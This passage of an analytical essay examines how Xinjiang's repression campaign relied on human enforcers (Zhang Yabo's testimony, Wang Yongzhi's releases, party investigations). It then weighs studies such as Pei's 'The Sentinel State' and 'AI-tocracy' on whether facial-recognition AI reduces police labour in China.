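This labour was also cheap for the government, which already paid the cadres' salaries and spent almost nothing on the ten-household units. The burden fell instead on the cadres' families, on the offices and hospitals they left, and on residents. Because the government could order people to work for no extra pay, it had little financial reason to buy machines, even good ones. ASPI notes that Xi himself had described mass campaigns as costly and burdensome, so he presumably knew about these effects.

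The need for human observers probably explains the village work teams best. They worked full-time, produced leads and wrote dossiers, and a system that could monitor and analyse conversations in homes might do much of this work. The million-person family stays look much more like participation for its own sake, with some surveillance attached. Some cadres watched recordings of party speeches with their hosts. The hosts could have watched alone, but the Party still wanted an official in the room, and better AI would not necessarily change that.

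## Testimony and discipline records: how reliable the enforcers were

An official in a family's home is of little use to the Party if he invents his notes or warns the family what to hide. Very few of Xinjiang's enforcers have described their work in public, so the evidence on whether they followed orders comes mostly from a few former officers, people who lived under surveillance, and leaked files on officials the Party punished.

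### Zhang Yabo's nine years in the police

Zhang Yabo, who served in Hotan prefecture from 2014 to 2023, has given the fullest account. A Han man from a poor village in Henan province, he moved to Xinjiang for college in 2006 and stayed to teach mathematics in a rural primary school. In late 2014 he became a guard at a detention centre, which raised his pay from about $400 a month to $650, according to The New York Times' *He Helped China Repress Uyghurs. He Says He’s a Victim, Too* (2026). He watched surveillance footage, handed out food and gathered incriminating information from detainees. He says that colleagues beat and tortured Uyghurs at the centre and that some died. At the time he accepted the government's claim that the detainees were terrorists and separatists.

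In late 2016 Zhang became a policeman in a village of about 1,700 residents, according to Vision Times' *Xinjiang Police Officer Zhang Yabo Defects to Germany* (2026), which summarises a report in the German magazine Der Spiegel. He kept files on suspects' contacts, religious activities and blood tests. He searched phones and made sure nobody prayed at the mosque. He also read the village committee's chat groups to see who was ill or had missed a compulsory Chinese class, and reported to his superiors every week.

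Zhang recalled that some of the work began with automatic alerts. If a household used more electricity than usual, the system alerted officers, who went to ask what had kept the family awake. The leaked IJOP app contained missions of exactly this kind, which supports Zhang's account.

His superiors often needed him elsewhere. For much of 2017 he travelled with bus convoys that took hundreds or thousands of handcuffed, hooded detainees to prisons across the region. In late 2018 he worked at a police station, searching prisoners his colleagues brought in at all hours, and then supervised about 3,000 Uyghurs the authorities had sent to pick cotton.

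In 2019 Zhang was stationed at the re-education headquarters of Hotan county. He says county officials there routinely hid how many people they had interned by under-reporting the number to their superiors. Zenz describes this in *Xinjiang’s Repression of Uyghurs Has Evolved, Not Ended*, a Foreign Policy article based on long conversations with Zhang. The officials had orders to detain people in large numbers, but a county with many detainees looked unstable, which could get its leaders into trouble.

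Zhang estimates that about a quarter of the adults in his village went to camps, not counting those who went to prison. If other counties hid their numbers too, the totals that senior officials gave in secret speeches may be too low. Years after the police began using the IJOP, the government may still not have known how many people it had locked up.

### How far the documents support him

Several outlets published Zhang's account on 16 April 2026. The Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation's *Unprecedented Whistleblower Testimony from Inside China's Police Apparatus* (2026) lists reports in Foreign Policy, Sourcing Journal and The Spectator, and a profile of him in Der Spiegel. Zenz directs the foundation's China research, so these reports are not fully independent of one another. The New York Times interviewed Zhang separately and published its profile later.

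He supplied copies of his police identification, pay and social security records, and photographs of himself at interrogations and propaganda sessions. He also gave Der Spiegel an internal instruction from August 2022 on how to screen villagers for mental illness. The World Uyghur Congress, an exile organisation, was deeply sceptical of him until it reviewed his papers.

These documents are good evidence that Zhang was a police officer in Xinjiang, but much weaker evidence of what he did and saw there. The New York Times could not corroborate the details, and the claim that county officials hid their numbers seems to come only from him. Zhang was also applying for asylum when he told his story. He insists that he never mistreated anybody and says that Uyghur assistants did many of the most abusive tasks. This may be true, but it also makes him look better.

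Published accounts differ on when he left. According to the Foreign Policy article, he resigned and fled the country in late 2023. But *Escaped Policeman from China Provides an Inside Look at the Police State* (Giesen, Obermaier and colleagues, 2026), the English edition of Der Spiegel's report, dates the start of his flight to August 2025, in a car park below Neuschwanstein castle. The New York Times also dates his asylum request to that summer. Most likely, the Foreign Policy article treated two separate events as one.

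In the longer version of his account, Zhang resigned in September 2023 for "family and health reasons" and signed a promise to keep state secrets. He worked as a barber in Guangzhou, where he encountered Christianity. He then paid 35,600 yuan for a place on a European tour and bribed officials for permission to leave China, which the government's exit controls should have denied him. He slipped away from the tour group with a laptop full of documents. Police later held his father overnight and threatened to imprison his mother.

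Before Zhang came forward, Baimurat had spoken about his work as an assistant, and CNN's *'Some are just psychopaths'* (2021) had told the story of a detective in exile, whom it called Jiang. An official of the World Uyghur Congress therefore exaggerated in calling Zhang the only one of China's millions of police to come forward. Jiang also described arrest quotas, though CNN could not confirm his claims. But these are three men out of more than 100,000. People who flee are presumably unhappier with the work than those who stay, so their accounts are better evidence of how the police operated than of how the average officer felt.

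### Uyghur assistants who could not resign

Zhang could leave the police by giving notice, but Uyghur assistants reportedly could not. Many of them had joined because they had no other good job or hoped that a uniform would protect them. Several sources told Zenz that superiors threatened to detain minority officers in a re-education camp if they tried to resign. In February 2018 an assistant in Kizilsu prefecture wrote on a legal advice website that he wanted to quit and that his superior had made the same threat.

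Quitting was dangerous for assistants, and managers also used pay to control them. A substantial share of their wages came as performance bonuses, which they lost if they missed their targets. This may partly explain why some Uyghur officers received so much less than the adverts promised. If bonuses made up 40 percent of a 4,700-yuan wage, for example (the percentage is hypothetical), an assistant who lost them all would take home 2,820 yuan.

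The evidence for the threats is thin. Zenz relied on informants in Xinjiang, visitors, and conversations with two other researchers, and the legal advice post is no longer online. But Baimurat's superiors also told recruits they could not quit, and the threat was believable in 2018, when officials were sending people to camps for much less.

The government had little trust in these officers. Byler told Zenz that the Uyghur police he saw patrolling streets and checking phones in Uyghur neighbourhoods in April 2018 carried no firearms. According to Zhang, Uyghur officials also had to eat pork as a loyalty test. An unarmed assistant who changed sides could warn a neighbour or lose a report, but could do little harm to the state. Keeping guns from people of doubtful loyalty is an old way to limit that risk, and it requires no technology.

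### Invented visits and invented suspects

Fear of punishment made people turn up for work, but they did not always do the work honestly. A woman from Xinjiang told Human Rights Watch in 2018 that the minders who were supposed to watch her under house arrest photographed her doing various things around the house and then went home. She said they later sent the pictures to their superiors as if they had taken them on different days.

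The minders' superiors had asked for photographs because they seemed hard to fake. Recording the time and place of each picture could have exposed the trick, but only if somebody compared the records. Local officials were already entering data from early morning until midnight with hardly any holidays, and being that tired gave them good reason to fake some of it. Human Rights Watch counted unreliable and incomplete data among the main problems with Chinese mass surveillance in general.

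Zhang describes the opposite kind of false report, in which officers did too much. From 2023 he had to produce one lead a week that could justify a detention. He often failed, and as punishment had to write self-criticisms and work 24-hour shifts. Officers who reported enough suspects could get time off. According to Vision Times, some of them made up cases. If they saw villagers playing basketball, they might report that the men were getting fit for violence.

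In an interview with Deutsche Welle, Zhang said that the police judged officers mainly by how many people they detained or sent back to prison, not by how much crime they prevented. Turkistan Times' *Former Chinese Police Officer Exposes Endless Prison Cycle in East Turkestan* (2026), a summary of the interview, gives the example of more than 60 Uyghurs who left Shaya prison in 2020. Prison staff handed them to the security police instead of their families. The police questioned them again and found reasons to resentence them, such as having prayed or worn a headscarf.

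Some of Xinjiang's police probably spent time on leads that other police had invented, which increased the labour the campaign needed. For example, if a county had 200 village officers who each had to supply one lead a week, and a third of the leads were false, that would be about 67 false leads a week, or nearly 3,500 a year. Each might require an arrest, an interrogation and a bed in a cell.

The false leads also get into the records. If the IJOP or a later system is trained on past detentions, it will classify the basketball players as extremists and flag more people like them. Minders who skip visits do less damage because they only leave gaps in the data.

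Leaders may not have seen an invented suspect as much of a failure. According to Zhang, the 2023 detentions were meant to frighten people into total submission, and officers were searching ten years of records for offences as small as missing a flag-raising ceremony. Arresting the wrong man frightens a village about as much as arresting the right one, so an officer who lies about whom he has caught can still be a useful enforcer.

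### Wang Yongzhi and the 7,000 releases

The most serious known case of disobedience involved Wang Yongzhi, who ran Yarkand, a county in southern Xinjiang where nearly all of the 900,000 residents were Uyghurs. *'Absolutely No Mercy'* (Ramzy and Buckley, 2019) reported on 403 pages of internal papers that a member of China's political establishment had leaked to The New York Times. The papers include an 11-page report on the party's investigation of Wang and his 15-page confession.

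Wang, who was Han, did as he was told at first. He built two large detention facilities and put 20,000 people in them. He more than doubled spending on security, including checkpoints and surveillance, to 1.37 billion yuan in 2017. At a rally he urged party members to wipe out terrorists. Then he quietly ordered the release of more than 7,000 detainees, over a third of those he had locked up.

According to the confession, he thought that mass detention would deepen resentment and lead to conflict. He also wanted a promotion, which required reducing poverty in the county, and he could not do that with so many working-age people in camps. He may have signed under duress, and party officials would have checked every word. But the investigators had no obvious reason to invent the releases, since the story embarrassed the party, which kept it from the public.

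In its official announcement in March 2018, the party accused Wang of bribery, forming cliques and acting against the central leadership's plan for Xinjiang, according to *Xinjiang official removed, expelled* (Cao, 2018) in the state newspaper China Daily. The announcement did not mention any releases. Only the internal report listed his refusal to "round up everyone who should be rounded up" as an offence. Anyone who read only the announcement would have taken this for an ordinary corruption case with some political language added.

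Wang disappeared from public view after September 2017, about half a year after the mass detentions began. So the party discovered what he was doing fairly quickly, but he had already freed thousands of people. Ramzy and Buckley do not say whether the authorities detained them again.

The party then used Wang's punishment for letting people go as a warning. Officials across Xinjiang had to listen to the report and the confession. Tobin (2022), in *The “Xinjiang Papers”*, found that the party committee of the regional agriculture department was studying the punishment by April 2018, and that study materials on it were online for the whole region by December.

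### The investigations of 2017

The papers also describe Gu Wensheng, the Han leader of another southern county, whom the party jailed for trying to slow the detentions and protect Uyghur officials. In August 2017 the party's discipline commission accused Zhang Jinbiao, a party secretary in Hotan prefecture, of failing to exert himself in counter-terrorism work and of taking bribes, according to DW's *Chinese official accused of failing to fight extremism* (2017). Wang's case makes it hard to know how much weight to give the bribery accusation.

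Party investigators in Xinjiang began over 12,000 cases against members in 2017 for offences in the "fight against separatism", according to official statistics cited by Ramzy and Buckley. That was more than 20 times as many as in 2016, when there must have been about 600. If most of those investigated were cadres, the party investigated roughly one in 80 of the region's million or so cadres in 2017.

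Disobedience did not necessarily rise twentyfold, because the party demanded far more of its members in 2017 than in 2016 and sent secret teams around the region to find those who were not doing enough. An official who did the same modest amount of work in both years might have been safe in 2016 and under investigation in 2017. The offences also varied. The party accused some Uyghur officials of protecting other Uyghurs, but other officials may have been guilty only of lacking enthusiasm.

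The number can't be used to estimate total disobedience either, because it leaves out everyone the inspectors missed, such as the minders with their photographs, and includes people who had done nothing wrong. It is more useful as evidence of how hard the party was working to make its officials obey, evidently because its leaders did not think orders and salaries would be enough.

The number of investigators is unknown, but if each case took two investigators one month, 12,000 cases would have kept 2,000 people busy for a year. That is a small number compared with the police force, but the investigators had to be more trustworthy than the people they investigated.

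Chen Quanguo also moved hundreds of officials from northern Xinjiang to the south to enforce the crackdown. Wang received 62 of them and privately complained that they did not know how to work with local officials and residents. Greitens would expect this weakness in a force of outsiders.

### Surveillance of the enforcers

Officials supervised the enforcers partly through technology, including the IJOP app's location records and the cameras that watched Baimurat. The police could also use telephone records to investigate people working for the state. Global Voices' *A leaked report exposes government's cover-up of repressions against Uyghurs in China* (2023) describes how officials in one county searched for people who had given information to Radio Free Asia. They examined 328 home phones and 171 office phones in the town where the information had leaked, and went through three months of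 call records.

If each phone averaged five calls a day, a modest figure assumed here for illustration, those records would list about 225,000 calls. Software can pick out the foreign numbers almost at once. A clerk reading 1,000 entries an hour would need about 225 hours, which is possible for one town but not as a routine check on every official in Xinjiang. The software therefore saves labour in supervising officials, but it did not put any village policemen out of work.

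Officials then responded to the leak much more crudely, by changing every phone number that had been in use for more than three years. The county had already forbidden cadres to answer foreign or unfamiliar calls, but the report includes a complaint that some still did.

Monitoring of this kind is better at catching an officer who is in the wrong place or talking to the wrong person than at catching a false report. The app could confirm that Zhang had stood outside a house, but not that the family inside had said what he wrote down. To check that, someone else had to visit the family, or a device had to record the conversation. A quota for leads has the same weakness, because a supervisor at his desk can count the leads but cannot see which are invented.

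The system also worked best on junior staff. The Hotan county officials who hid the internment numbers also compiled them, so a system that depended on their figures could not expose them. If the camps had sent each admission directly to the regional capital, for example by scanning detainees' faces at the gate, the county would have found it much harder to hide anyone, even with the same number of guards.

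Tobin attributes officials' obedience much more to pressure from other people than to machines. Senior cadres appoint the cadres below them and receive their reports, so anyone who questions an order risks their career and connections. Cadres also attended regular study sessions on what the leadership wanted and what happened to those who failed to deliver it. Tobin concludes that the system broadly works in the short term because human surveillance is so extensive and officials risk so much by disobeying. The Party used such methods long before it introduced electronic monitoring, so it is difficult to say how much the monitoring added.

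### Leaks

The Party could make officials detain people more easily than it could make them keep secrets. The leaker of the papers on Wang hoped to stop Xi and other leaders from escaping blame for the detentions. According to *The Karakax List*, the list itself came from the same source inside Xinjiang as the June 2017 bulletins. Zhang says that in early 2020 the authorities ordered local security forces to destroy every file on the camps. The order suggests that the authorities no longer trusted everyone with access to the files.

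Police were still revealing secrets in 2026. Radio Free Asia's *China covered up the cause of a detained Uyghur father’s death* (October 2026) reports that police confirmed Yasinjan Toxti had died in a camp in 2018, not in a traffic accident as the authorities had claimed. The police may not have meant to defy anyone, since an officer can give away a secret by answering a question carelessly. But this one took eight years to come out, and many others presumably never have.

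A ruler who replaced most of his clerks with software might well suffer fewer leaks, because fewer people would be in a position to leak. But the leaks he did suffer could be much larger, because one intruder can copy all the records in a database. Zenz explains that the Xinjiang Police Files came from a hacker who broke into police computers, so no officer had to turn against the government.

### How much loyalty the campaign needed

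Officials interned perhaps a million people or more while assistants were afraid to resign and county leaders had private doubts. This is the strongest evidence that a ruler can manage without much loyalty. When Wang stopped cooperating, the party removed him and the detentions continued. There seems to be no public record of a whole police unit in Xinjiang refusing orders.

Zhang only partly fits this picture. He became reluctant to enter villagers' homes and search their messages, but he kept doing it. By 2023 he was taking home about $1,250 a month, with free parking and quicker hospital treatment, though he could see his wife and son only about once a month. But he did not grow despondent until late 2018, when the worst of the mass internment was well under way. When he heard foreign criticism of forced labour, he accepted the government's denial and "didn't think much about it". During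 the most violent years he was a fairly willing policeman, and many other Han officers may have been too. The evidence that frightened, reluctant people did the work in 2017 is thinner and comes mainly from the Uyghur assistants.

The campaign was also a fairly easy test of obedience. Officers mostly dealt with unarmed people one household at a time, with plenty of colleagues nearby. No large crowd challenged them, so it remains unknown whether the assistants would have beaten or shot other Uyghurs to save the government. Pay and supervision may keep officers obedient during routine policing but fail to do so in an uprising, when a refusal to obey can bring down a ruler, as it did in Tunisia.

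A disloyal agent could do far more harm at a high rank than at a low one. If Zhang had deliberately missed his quota every week, he would have spared the village at most 52 detentions a year, and would have needed about 135 years to match the 7,000 people Wang released within months. The government could therefore tolerate considerable reluctance among village policemen as long as it watched the county leaders closely.

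This limits what automation could do for a ruler worried about loyalty. Machines could have replaced every checkpoint guard in Yarkand without stopping Wang, because he gave the orders. Direct electronic reports of each release might have exposed him within days, provided the staff who entered them did not work for him.

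## Studies of the rest of China: informants, AI purchases and police hiring

Nobody can tell how many police Xinjiang would have needed without its cameras, because so much in the region changed at once. Comparisons are better in the rest of China, where local governments bought surveillance equipment at different times and faced different amounts of unrest, so researchers can check what happened to policing after a purchase. Two national studies seem to reach opposite conclusions. Pei's book *The Sentinel State* (2024) argues that surveillance in China depends mainly on people and organisation. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) finds that police hiring falls in the year after a police department buys facial-recognition AI.

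### Counting informants from county yearbooks

The government does not publish national totals for its informants or for the people it watches. But most of China's nearly 3,000 county-level governments publish yearbooks in which officials list their achievements, and some contain local figures. Pei spent six years going through such sources. He converted the local figures into shares of the local population and applied those shares to the whole country.

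In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), Pei estimates that informants make up between 0.7 and 1.1 percent of China's population of 1.4 billion, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people. These informants are ordinary people, such as students and neighbours, who report to local officials. The estimate excludes the more specialised informants who work for the police.

The people under surveillance are on two lists. The police run Key Populations, which consists mostly of former convicts and drug users. Behuniak (2024), in *Professor Minxin Pei on his book “The Sentinel State”*, reports Pei's estimate that it covers about 35 in every 10,000 people, or 4.9 million nationwide. Local authorities run Key Individuals, which has many more political targets, such as people who repeatedly petition the government. Pei thinks this list is 15 to 50 percent longer, or 5.6 to 7.4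 million people.

Together the lists would have 10.5 to 12.3 million names. Pei's published range is wider, at 7.3 to 12.7 million, and its upper end is slightly under 1 percent of the population. Members of Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, qualify for either list, so some people may be on both, and the number of people under surveillance may be lower than the number of names.

The estimate's weak point is its sample. Pei's list of local sources, *Yearbooks and Local Gazettes Referenced in Guarding Dictatorship*, includes volumes on the 1990s as well as the late 2010s. It has four separate years for Bayan, a county in the north-east, but only one for several other places. Counties that had recruited many informants also had more reason to boast about it in their yearbooks, which would make the national estimate too high. The method can support an estimate of roughly ten million informants,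 but not a much more precise one.

### How much work the informants do

In *Inside China's citizen spy network*, a 2024 WBUR radio interview, Pei says that informants supplied an average of 0.4 pieces of information each, presumably per year. He concludes that about 60 percent of them report nothing, but that is the minimum, because the share would be higher if any informant supplied more than one piece.

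Pei thinks many informants do nothing because they could not safely refuse the role. A taxi driver who turns down the police may lose his licence at the next renewal, so he agrees and then doesn't spy on anybody. This is the mildest form of the loyalty problem, but it is extremely common.

At 0.4 reports each a year, the informants would produce 3.9 to 6.2 million reports. If each report took two hours to gather, write up and read, the total would be 8 to 12 million hours a year, or only 4,000 to 6,000 full-time jobs in the whole of China. About 3 percent of the reports concern dissidents and other people the Party considers enemies. The number of informants is therefore a very poor guide to how much labour surveillance takes.

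Pei replies that even idle informants deter people, because nobody knows which colleague might be reporting. This is plausible, but it implies that most informants act as a deterrent while doing little surveillance work.

Pei has better evidence of labour in other parts of the system. Under grid management, one full-time attendant looks after about 1,000 people. If the grids covered everybody in China, they would need 1.4 million attendants, compared with about 2 million uniformed police. Police must also check regularly on everyone in Key Populations and fill in the paperwork, which they reportedly dislike. Around sensitive dates, such as the annual session of the national legislature, local authorities may assign five people to watch one target. Doing this for 1 percent of ten million people would take half a million watchers.

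China can have a small secret police because universities, state companies and neighbourhood committees do much of the surveillance, and some of them also pay for it. Pei estimates that the main domestic force has 60,000 to 100,000 officers. At the Stasi's ratio of officers to population, China would need 8.4 million, according to Kuo's interview with Pei, *‘The Sentinel State’*.

But labour and organisation alone do not explain why the secret police is small, because this division of labour also uses machines. *China’s Governance in the “New Era” of Xi Jinping*, Perry's review of Pei's book and three others, describes the grids as having surveillance cameras as well as staff. *Xi Jinping’s Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, also describes digital technology merging with grassroots organisations.

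### Blind spots in the technology

Pei thinks that people overrate surveillance technology, which is easy to evade. *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State* (Cheung, 2024) gives his examples: a mask or hat can defeat a face-recognition camera, and aluminium foil around a phone stops the police from tracking it. An informant is harder to evade because the target does not know who the informant is. Cameras also need constant cleaning because China is dusty. Local governments pay about 85 percent of the cost of domestic security, and many cannot afford to keep repairing and upgrading the equipment.

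The protests against COVID lockdowns in late 2022 only partly support this argument. Many protesters wore masks and hoods to hide from cameras, but they carried their phones, and police used the location data to work out who had been there. Officers still had to visit these people at home and, according to Pei, visited every one of them. The authorities crushed the protests within 48 hours.

Pei's main criticism is that the system watches known threats and cannot foresee new ones, such as the protesters, who were not on the watch lists. But this criticism applies equally to the informants, who mostly report on what the public thinks. Pei suspects that Xi Jinping's subordinates did not want to tell him how bad things were. If so, the government failed because officials hid the truth from Xi, and better surveillance of the public would not have solved that.

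Pei's history of the system also leaves more room for machines to replace people than his conclusion does. He says that after 1949 the Party was poor but had plenty of people, so it used labour in place of capital and technology. In the 1980s local police did not even have cameras to photograph crime scenes. If poverty is one reason the system came to depend on people, a richer government with cheaper machines might depend on people less.

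Pei expects imported Chinese hardware to improve other governments' surveillance substantially. But he thinks most autocrats could not recruit millions of mostly unpaid informants, because they lack party cells in every workplace and have much less power over people's jobs and licences. He is probably right about the informants, but how much their absence matters depends on how much control the equipment provides without them.

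### How *AI-tocracy* measured the effect of AI

Beraja and colleagues mainly studied China's more than 300 prefectures, the level of government between province and county. They used news reports collected by the GDELT project, a global database of events, to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They also searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 companies that make facial-recognition AI. Police and other security agencies had signed 28,023 of the contracts with these companies.

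They first checked whether unrest leads police to buy AI. A big city has more protests and more contracts than a small one, so they compared each prefecture with itself at other times rather than with other prefectures. This method, called fixed effects, also removes changes that affected the whole country in the same quarter. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), AI purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

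This makes it harder to find out whether AI reduces unrest. If police buy AI because people are protesting, places with more AI may have more protests even if the AI works. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this problem:

1. **Find weather that predicts unrest.** A statistical program searched 18 weather measurements and their combinations, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. One of the top predictors was thunder on a day of unrest elsewhere.
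2. **Score each prefecture's weather.** The score is the amount of unrest that the weather would lead one to expect in that quarter. Local police have no influence over it.
3. **Compare the response.** If AI suppresses unrest, the same protest-friendly weather should produce less unrest where the police already have more AI.

It did produce less. With all quantities in standard deviations, the basic estimate is

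effect of weather on unrest = 0.918 − 0.227 × (AI stock above average).

In a prefecture with an average stock of AI, weather that is one standard deviation more conducive to unrest raises unrest by 0.918. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more AI, the same weather raises unrest by 0.691, a quarter less. The true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about half.

Several checks support the result. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, so the result probably isn't explained by well-run prefectures buying more technology. Surveillance cameras alone had no clear effect either, but cameras and AI together reduced the effect of the weather by more than half. The result also barely changed when the researchers accounted for past police hiring. This suggests that AI gave the police more control for a given amount of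 hiring, which is close to a reduction in labour intensity.

Unlike the weather, the AI purchases were within people's control, so prefectures that bought a lot of AI may also have become stricter in other ways at the same time. Still, Beraja and colleagues measured a result. ChinaFile warns that analysts of Chinese surveillance too often mistake official rhetoric for results.

### Fewer recruits on patrol

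The hiring result comes from a separate analysis in the study's online appendix. Beraja and colleagues counted new police recruits in each prefecture and year and sorted their jobs into desk work and field work, such as patrols. They compared hiring with the number of AI contracts in the previous year, again using fixed effects.

An increase of one standard deviation in AI was associated with a decrease of 0.072 standard deviations in police recruits. That is about six fewer recruits, or 10 percent, since the average prefecture hired about 59 police a year, with a standard deviation of 85. The share of recruits in desk jobs rose by 4.4 to 4.7 percentage points.

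The average police department in the data hired 32 people a year, 14 of them for desk jobs. If the same proportion applied to the average prefecture, the change would look like this:

| Yearly recruits | Average AI purchases | One standard deviation more |
|---|---|---|
| Desk | 26 | 26 |
| Patrol and other field work | 33 | 27 |
| **Total** | **59** | **53** |

So the police don't seem to have hired extra analysts to handle what the AI produced. The share of desk jobs rose because the departments hired fewer people for patrols. AI seems to have replaced some human labour in collecting data, and perhaps in one part of acting, which is being seen on the street.

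The hiring result is much weaker causal evidence than the weather result. The estimate of −0.072 has a standard error of 0.039, so it is not statistically significant at the 5 percent level, although the estimate for desk jobs is. The analysis adjusts for local government revenue and population but uses nothing like the weather to isolate the effect of buying AI. A department may buy AI because it expects to be short of recruits, or it may have few vacancies because it hired heavily the year before.

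The effect is also small nationally. If every prefecture bought one standard deviation more AI, the police would hire about 2,100 fewer people a year, or 0.1 percent of the uniformed force.

### Better information and higher police budgets

An earlier study, Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020), suggests that digital surveillance can create police work. Xu examined the Golden Shield Project, which the Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. The project's first phase linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and railway stations. About 40 prefectures had finished this phase by 2005, and roughly 280 finished later. Xu compared how spending on police, prosecutors and courts changed in the counties of each group.

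After 2005, spending rose 3.6 to 11.6 percent more in the counties with finished systems, depending on the statistical method. The central government paid for most of the Golden Shield separately, so the cost of the computers alone does not explain the increase.

Xu's explanation is that a ruler who can't identify his most determined opponents has to buy support from everybody, for example with welfare. Once surveillance identifies them, he can arrest them instead. Welfare spending did grow more slowly in the counties with finished systems. In the project's second phase, the government installed street-camera networks in 660 pilot counties. Recorded political arrests there rose by about 0.1 per county per year relative to other counties, compared with an average of 0.13. The increase is proportionally large but amounts to about one extra recorded arrest a year for every ten counties. Leaving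 out Xinjiang, Tibet and Beijing did not weaken the main estimate.

Xu also argues in the article's conclusion that digital surveillance "relies less on human agents". The article does not test this claim, because its data cover spending and arrests but not staff. If anything, the higher spending suggests the opposite. When a blacklisted petitioner books a train ticket to Beijing, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the journey. The larger budgets may have paid for more of this work, though they may also have gone on wages and vehicles.

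This may be compatible with *AI-tocracy*. Xu's spending figures end in 2007 and concern databases that police used to identify people to pursue, whereas facial recognition can take over some of the watching. A department could also hire fewer people and still spend more, especially if desk officers cost more than patrol officers.

### How labour can be the backbone while AI replaces patrols

*AI-tocracy* counts police recruits, but most of the people Pei counts are informants, grid attendants and local officials, who would not appear in police hiring data. Both studies are consistent with a police department sending out fewer patrols because cameras can recognise faces in the street, while the neighbourhood committee keeps visiting former convicts at home.

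The studies disagree more about how much the technology matters. Pei calls labour and organisation the "backbone" of surveillance, while the weather result in *AI-tocracy* suggests that AI noticeably reduces unrest without extra police. Both could be true, because the prefectures in *AI-tocracy* all had the Party, its grids and its informants already. The study therefore estimates what AI adds to that system, not what AI could do without it. A foreign government that bought the same software might get a much smaller benefit.

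Pei has stronger evidence that China's system needs a lot of labour now than that it always will. He acknowledges that little is known about how the high-tech part works, because the technical details are secret. The yearbooks he uses also cannot show how many attendants or watchers better software would make unnecessary.

### Whether the hiring result applies to Xinjiang

*AI-tocracy* is poor evidence that AI would save even more labour in Xinjiang than elsewhere, partly because its data miss so much of what happened there. One might expect a larger saving because most of Xinjiang's recruits patrolled streets and staffed checkpoints, the kind of work that AI seems to have reduced elsewhere.

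The main analysis leaves out provincial governments' contracts because it has to match each purchase with a prefecture. Such contracts make up almost 40 percent of Xinjiang's public security AI contracts. A prefecture could therefore appear to have little AI while its police used a system that the regional government bought.

The hiring data have a bigger gap. They come from OffCN, a private company that serves people seeking public-sector jobs, and show an average of 59 recruits per prefecture, or only about 20,000 a year for the whole country. Xinjiang alone hired about 69,000 in Chen Quanguo's first year if it filled 71 percent of its advertised police posts.

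The data cannot include most of these recruits. If Xinjiang's 14 prefectures had hired tens of thousands of people in a year or two, the standard deviation of yearly hiring would be far above 85. Even if every other prefecture hired exactly the average number every year, the data could include at most about 25,000 recruits in Xinjiang for 2016 and 2017 combined. The data most likely leave out assistant police, and may also cover Xinjiang poorly in general.

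If the data omit police assistants across China, the national result is also less certain. A department that buys AI might hire fewer regular officers for patrols and more assistants, who are cheaper. The data would then show a fall in hiring even if the number of people on patrol stayed the same.

Even if AI had reduced hiring by 10 percent in Xinjiang as well, the effect would be hard to see. Chen's government would have hired 69,000 people instead of 77,000, and the figures would still have shown a huge increase.

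National averages are also a poor guide to Xinjiang because the authorities there tried to monitor nearly all Muslims. Pei believes that the Chinese system works because it concentrates on about 1 percent of the population, and that having to watch 2 percent might overwhelm it. By his reasoning, Xinjiang should have needed far more people, and Urumqi's grids did have about one person for every 47 residents, counting police and volunteers, compared with one full-time attendant for every 1,000 people in his description of the rest of China.

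The Ministry of State Security may also have a larger role in Xinjiang than elsewhere. In *Piercing the Veil of Secrecy*, Pei (2024) describes the ministry as secondary in domestic political spying but notes that its targets include ethnic minorities. OffCN's listings of police jobs would also omit the ministry's officers.

Control expanded so fast during the surge of 2016 and 2017 that any labour saved by AI would be hard to see. If the equipment did replace people in Xinjiang, the effect should be easier to see later, after the police had installed most of it and the government had stopped expanding the force.

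## Xinjiang after 2019: whether technology replaced staff

Visitors to Xinjiang have seen far fewer police since the mass internments wound down in 2019, which is what should happen if cameras and databases can replace police. But this is weak evidence that the technology can do so, because nobody outside the government knows how many police Xinjiang still employs, and the government also changed how it controlled people.

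### Fewer checkpoints

About three years into the campaign, The Independent still described towns ringed by large police checkpoints with face recognition. An Associated Press reporter who visited twice in 2021 found that many checkpoints, police stations and surveillance cameras had gone, along with the armoured vehicles and nearly all the razor wire around public buildings.

In Global Voices' *How China is trying to turn Xinjiang from concentration camp into tourist paradise* (2024), a traveller who visited in 2019 describes returning in 2023. The checkpoints between cities and the face scanners in parks and markets had disappeared. The traveller took a taxi to Upal, a town the authorities had barred the traveller from visiting in 2019. In Yarkand, police still registered the traveller on arrival, but in 2019 they had not let the traveller leave the railway station. *"Seeing for myself"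 in Xinjiang* (2026) describes a trip that Gabriel, a blogger, took alone by train in September 2026, with stops in Yarkand, Kashgar, Khargilik and Hotan.

The scholar Patrik Meyer spent a week in Xinjiang in 2023, seven years after his previous visit. He reports in Fair Observer's *Cultural Genocide the Reality on the Ground in Xinjiang* that he saw no checkpoints and few police. He was travelling with Chinese researchers, he says in *Lives of Uyghurs in Xinjiang settling into new normal*. Reporters from Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, went on a media tour, and their article *After years of brutal repression, China's Communist Party tries to turn Xinjiang into a tourism hotspot* says that a vast network of face-recognition cameras replaced the checkpoints. Visitors can see that checkpoints have gone and that cameras are present, but they can't tell from this whether the cameras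 made the guards unnecessary.

Visitors mostly see cities, where the government has the most reason to make policing less visible. The Associated Press found tighter control deep in the countryside, where Han officials ran villages. But some of these visitors were not on official tours, and their accounts match those of visitors who were, so visible policing in the cities almost certainly fell a great deal.

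The authorities still had plenty of people for some jobs. A rotating group of plain-clothes minders followed two journalists day and night on their two-week trip in 2021, according to Reuters' *In China's new Xinjiang patriotic tourism, police and propaganda*. A convoy of a dozen cars tailed the Associated Press reporter through Aksu at four in the morning. If each car held two people, 24 people would have been following one small group of journalists. These minders may not have been police, and foreign reporters are an unusual target, but the security services evidently did not rely on cameras to follow them.

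### No staff figures

Zenz and Leibold's count of police job adverts ends in 2017, and nobody seems to have published a comparable count for the years after 2019. There is no public data series on the number of police or convenience police stations still open.

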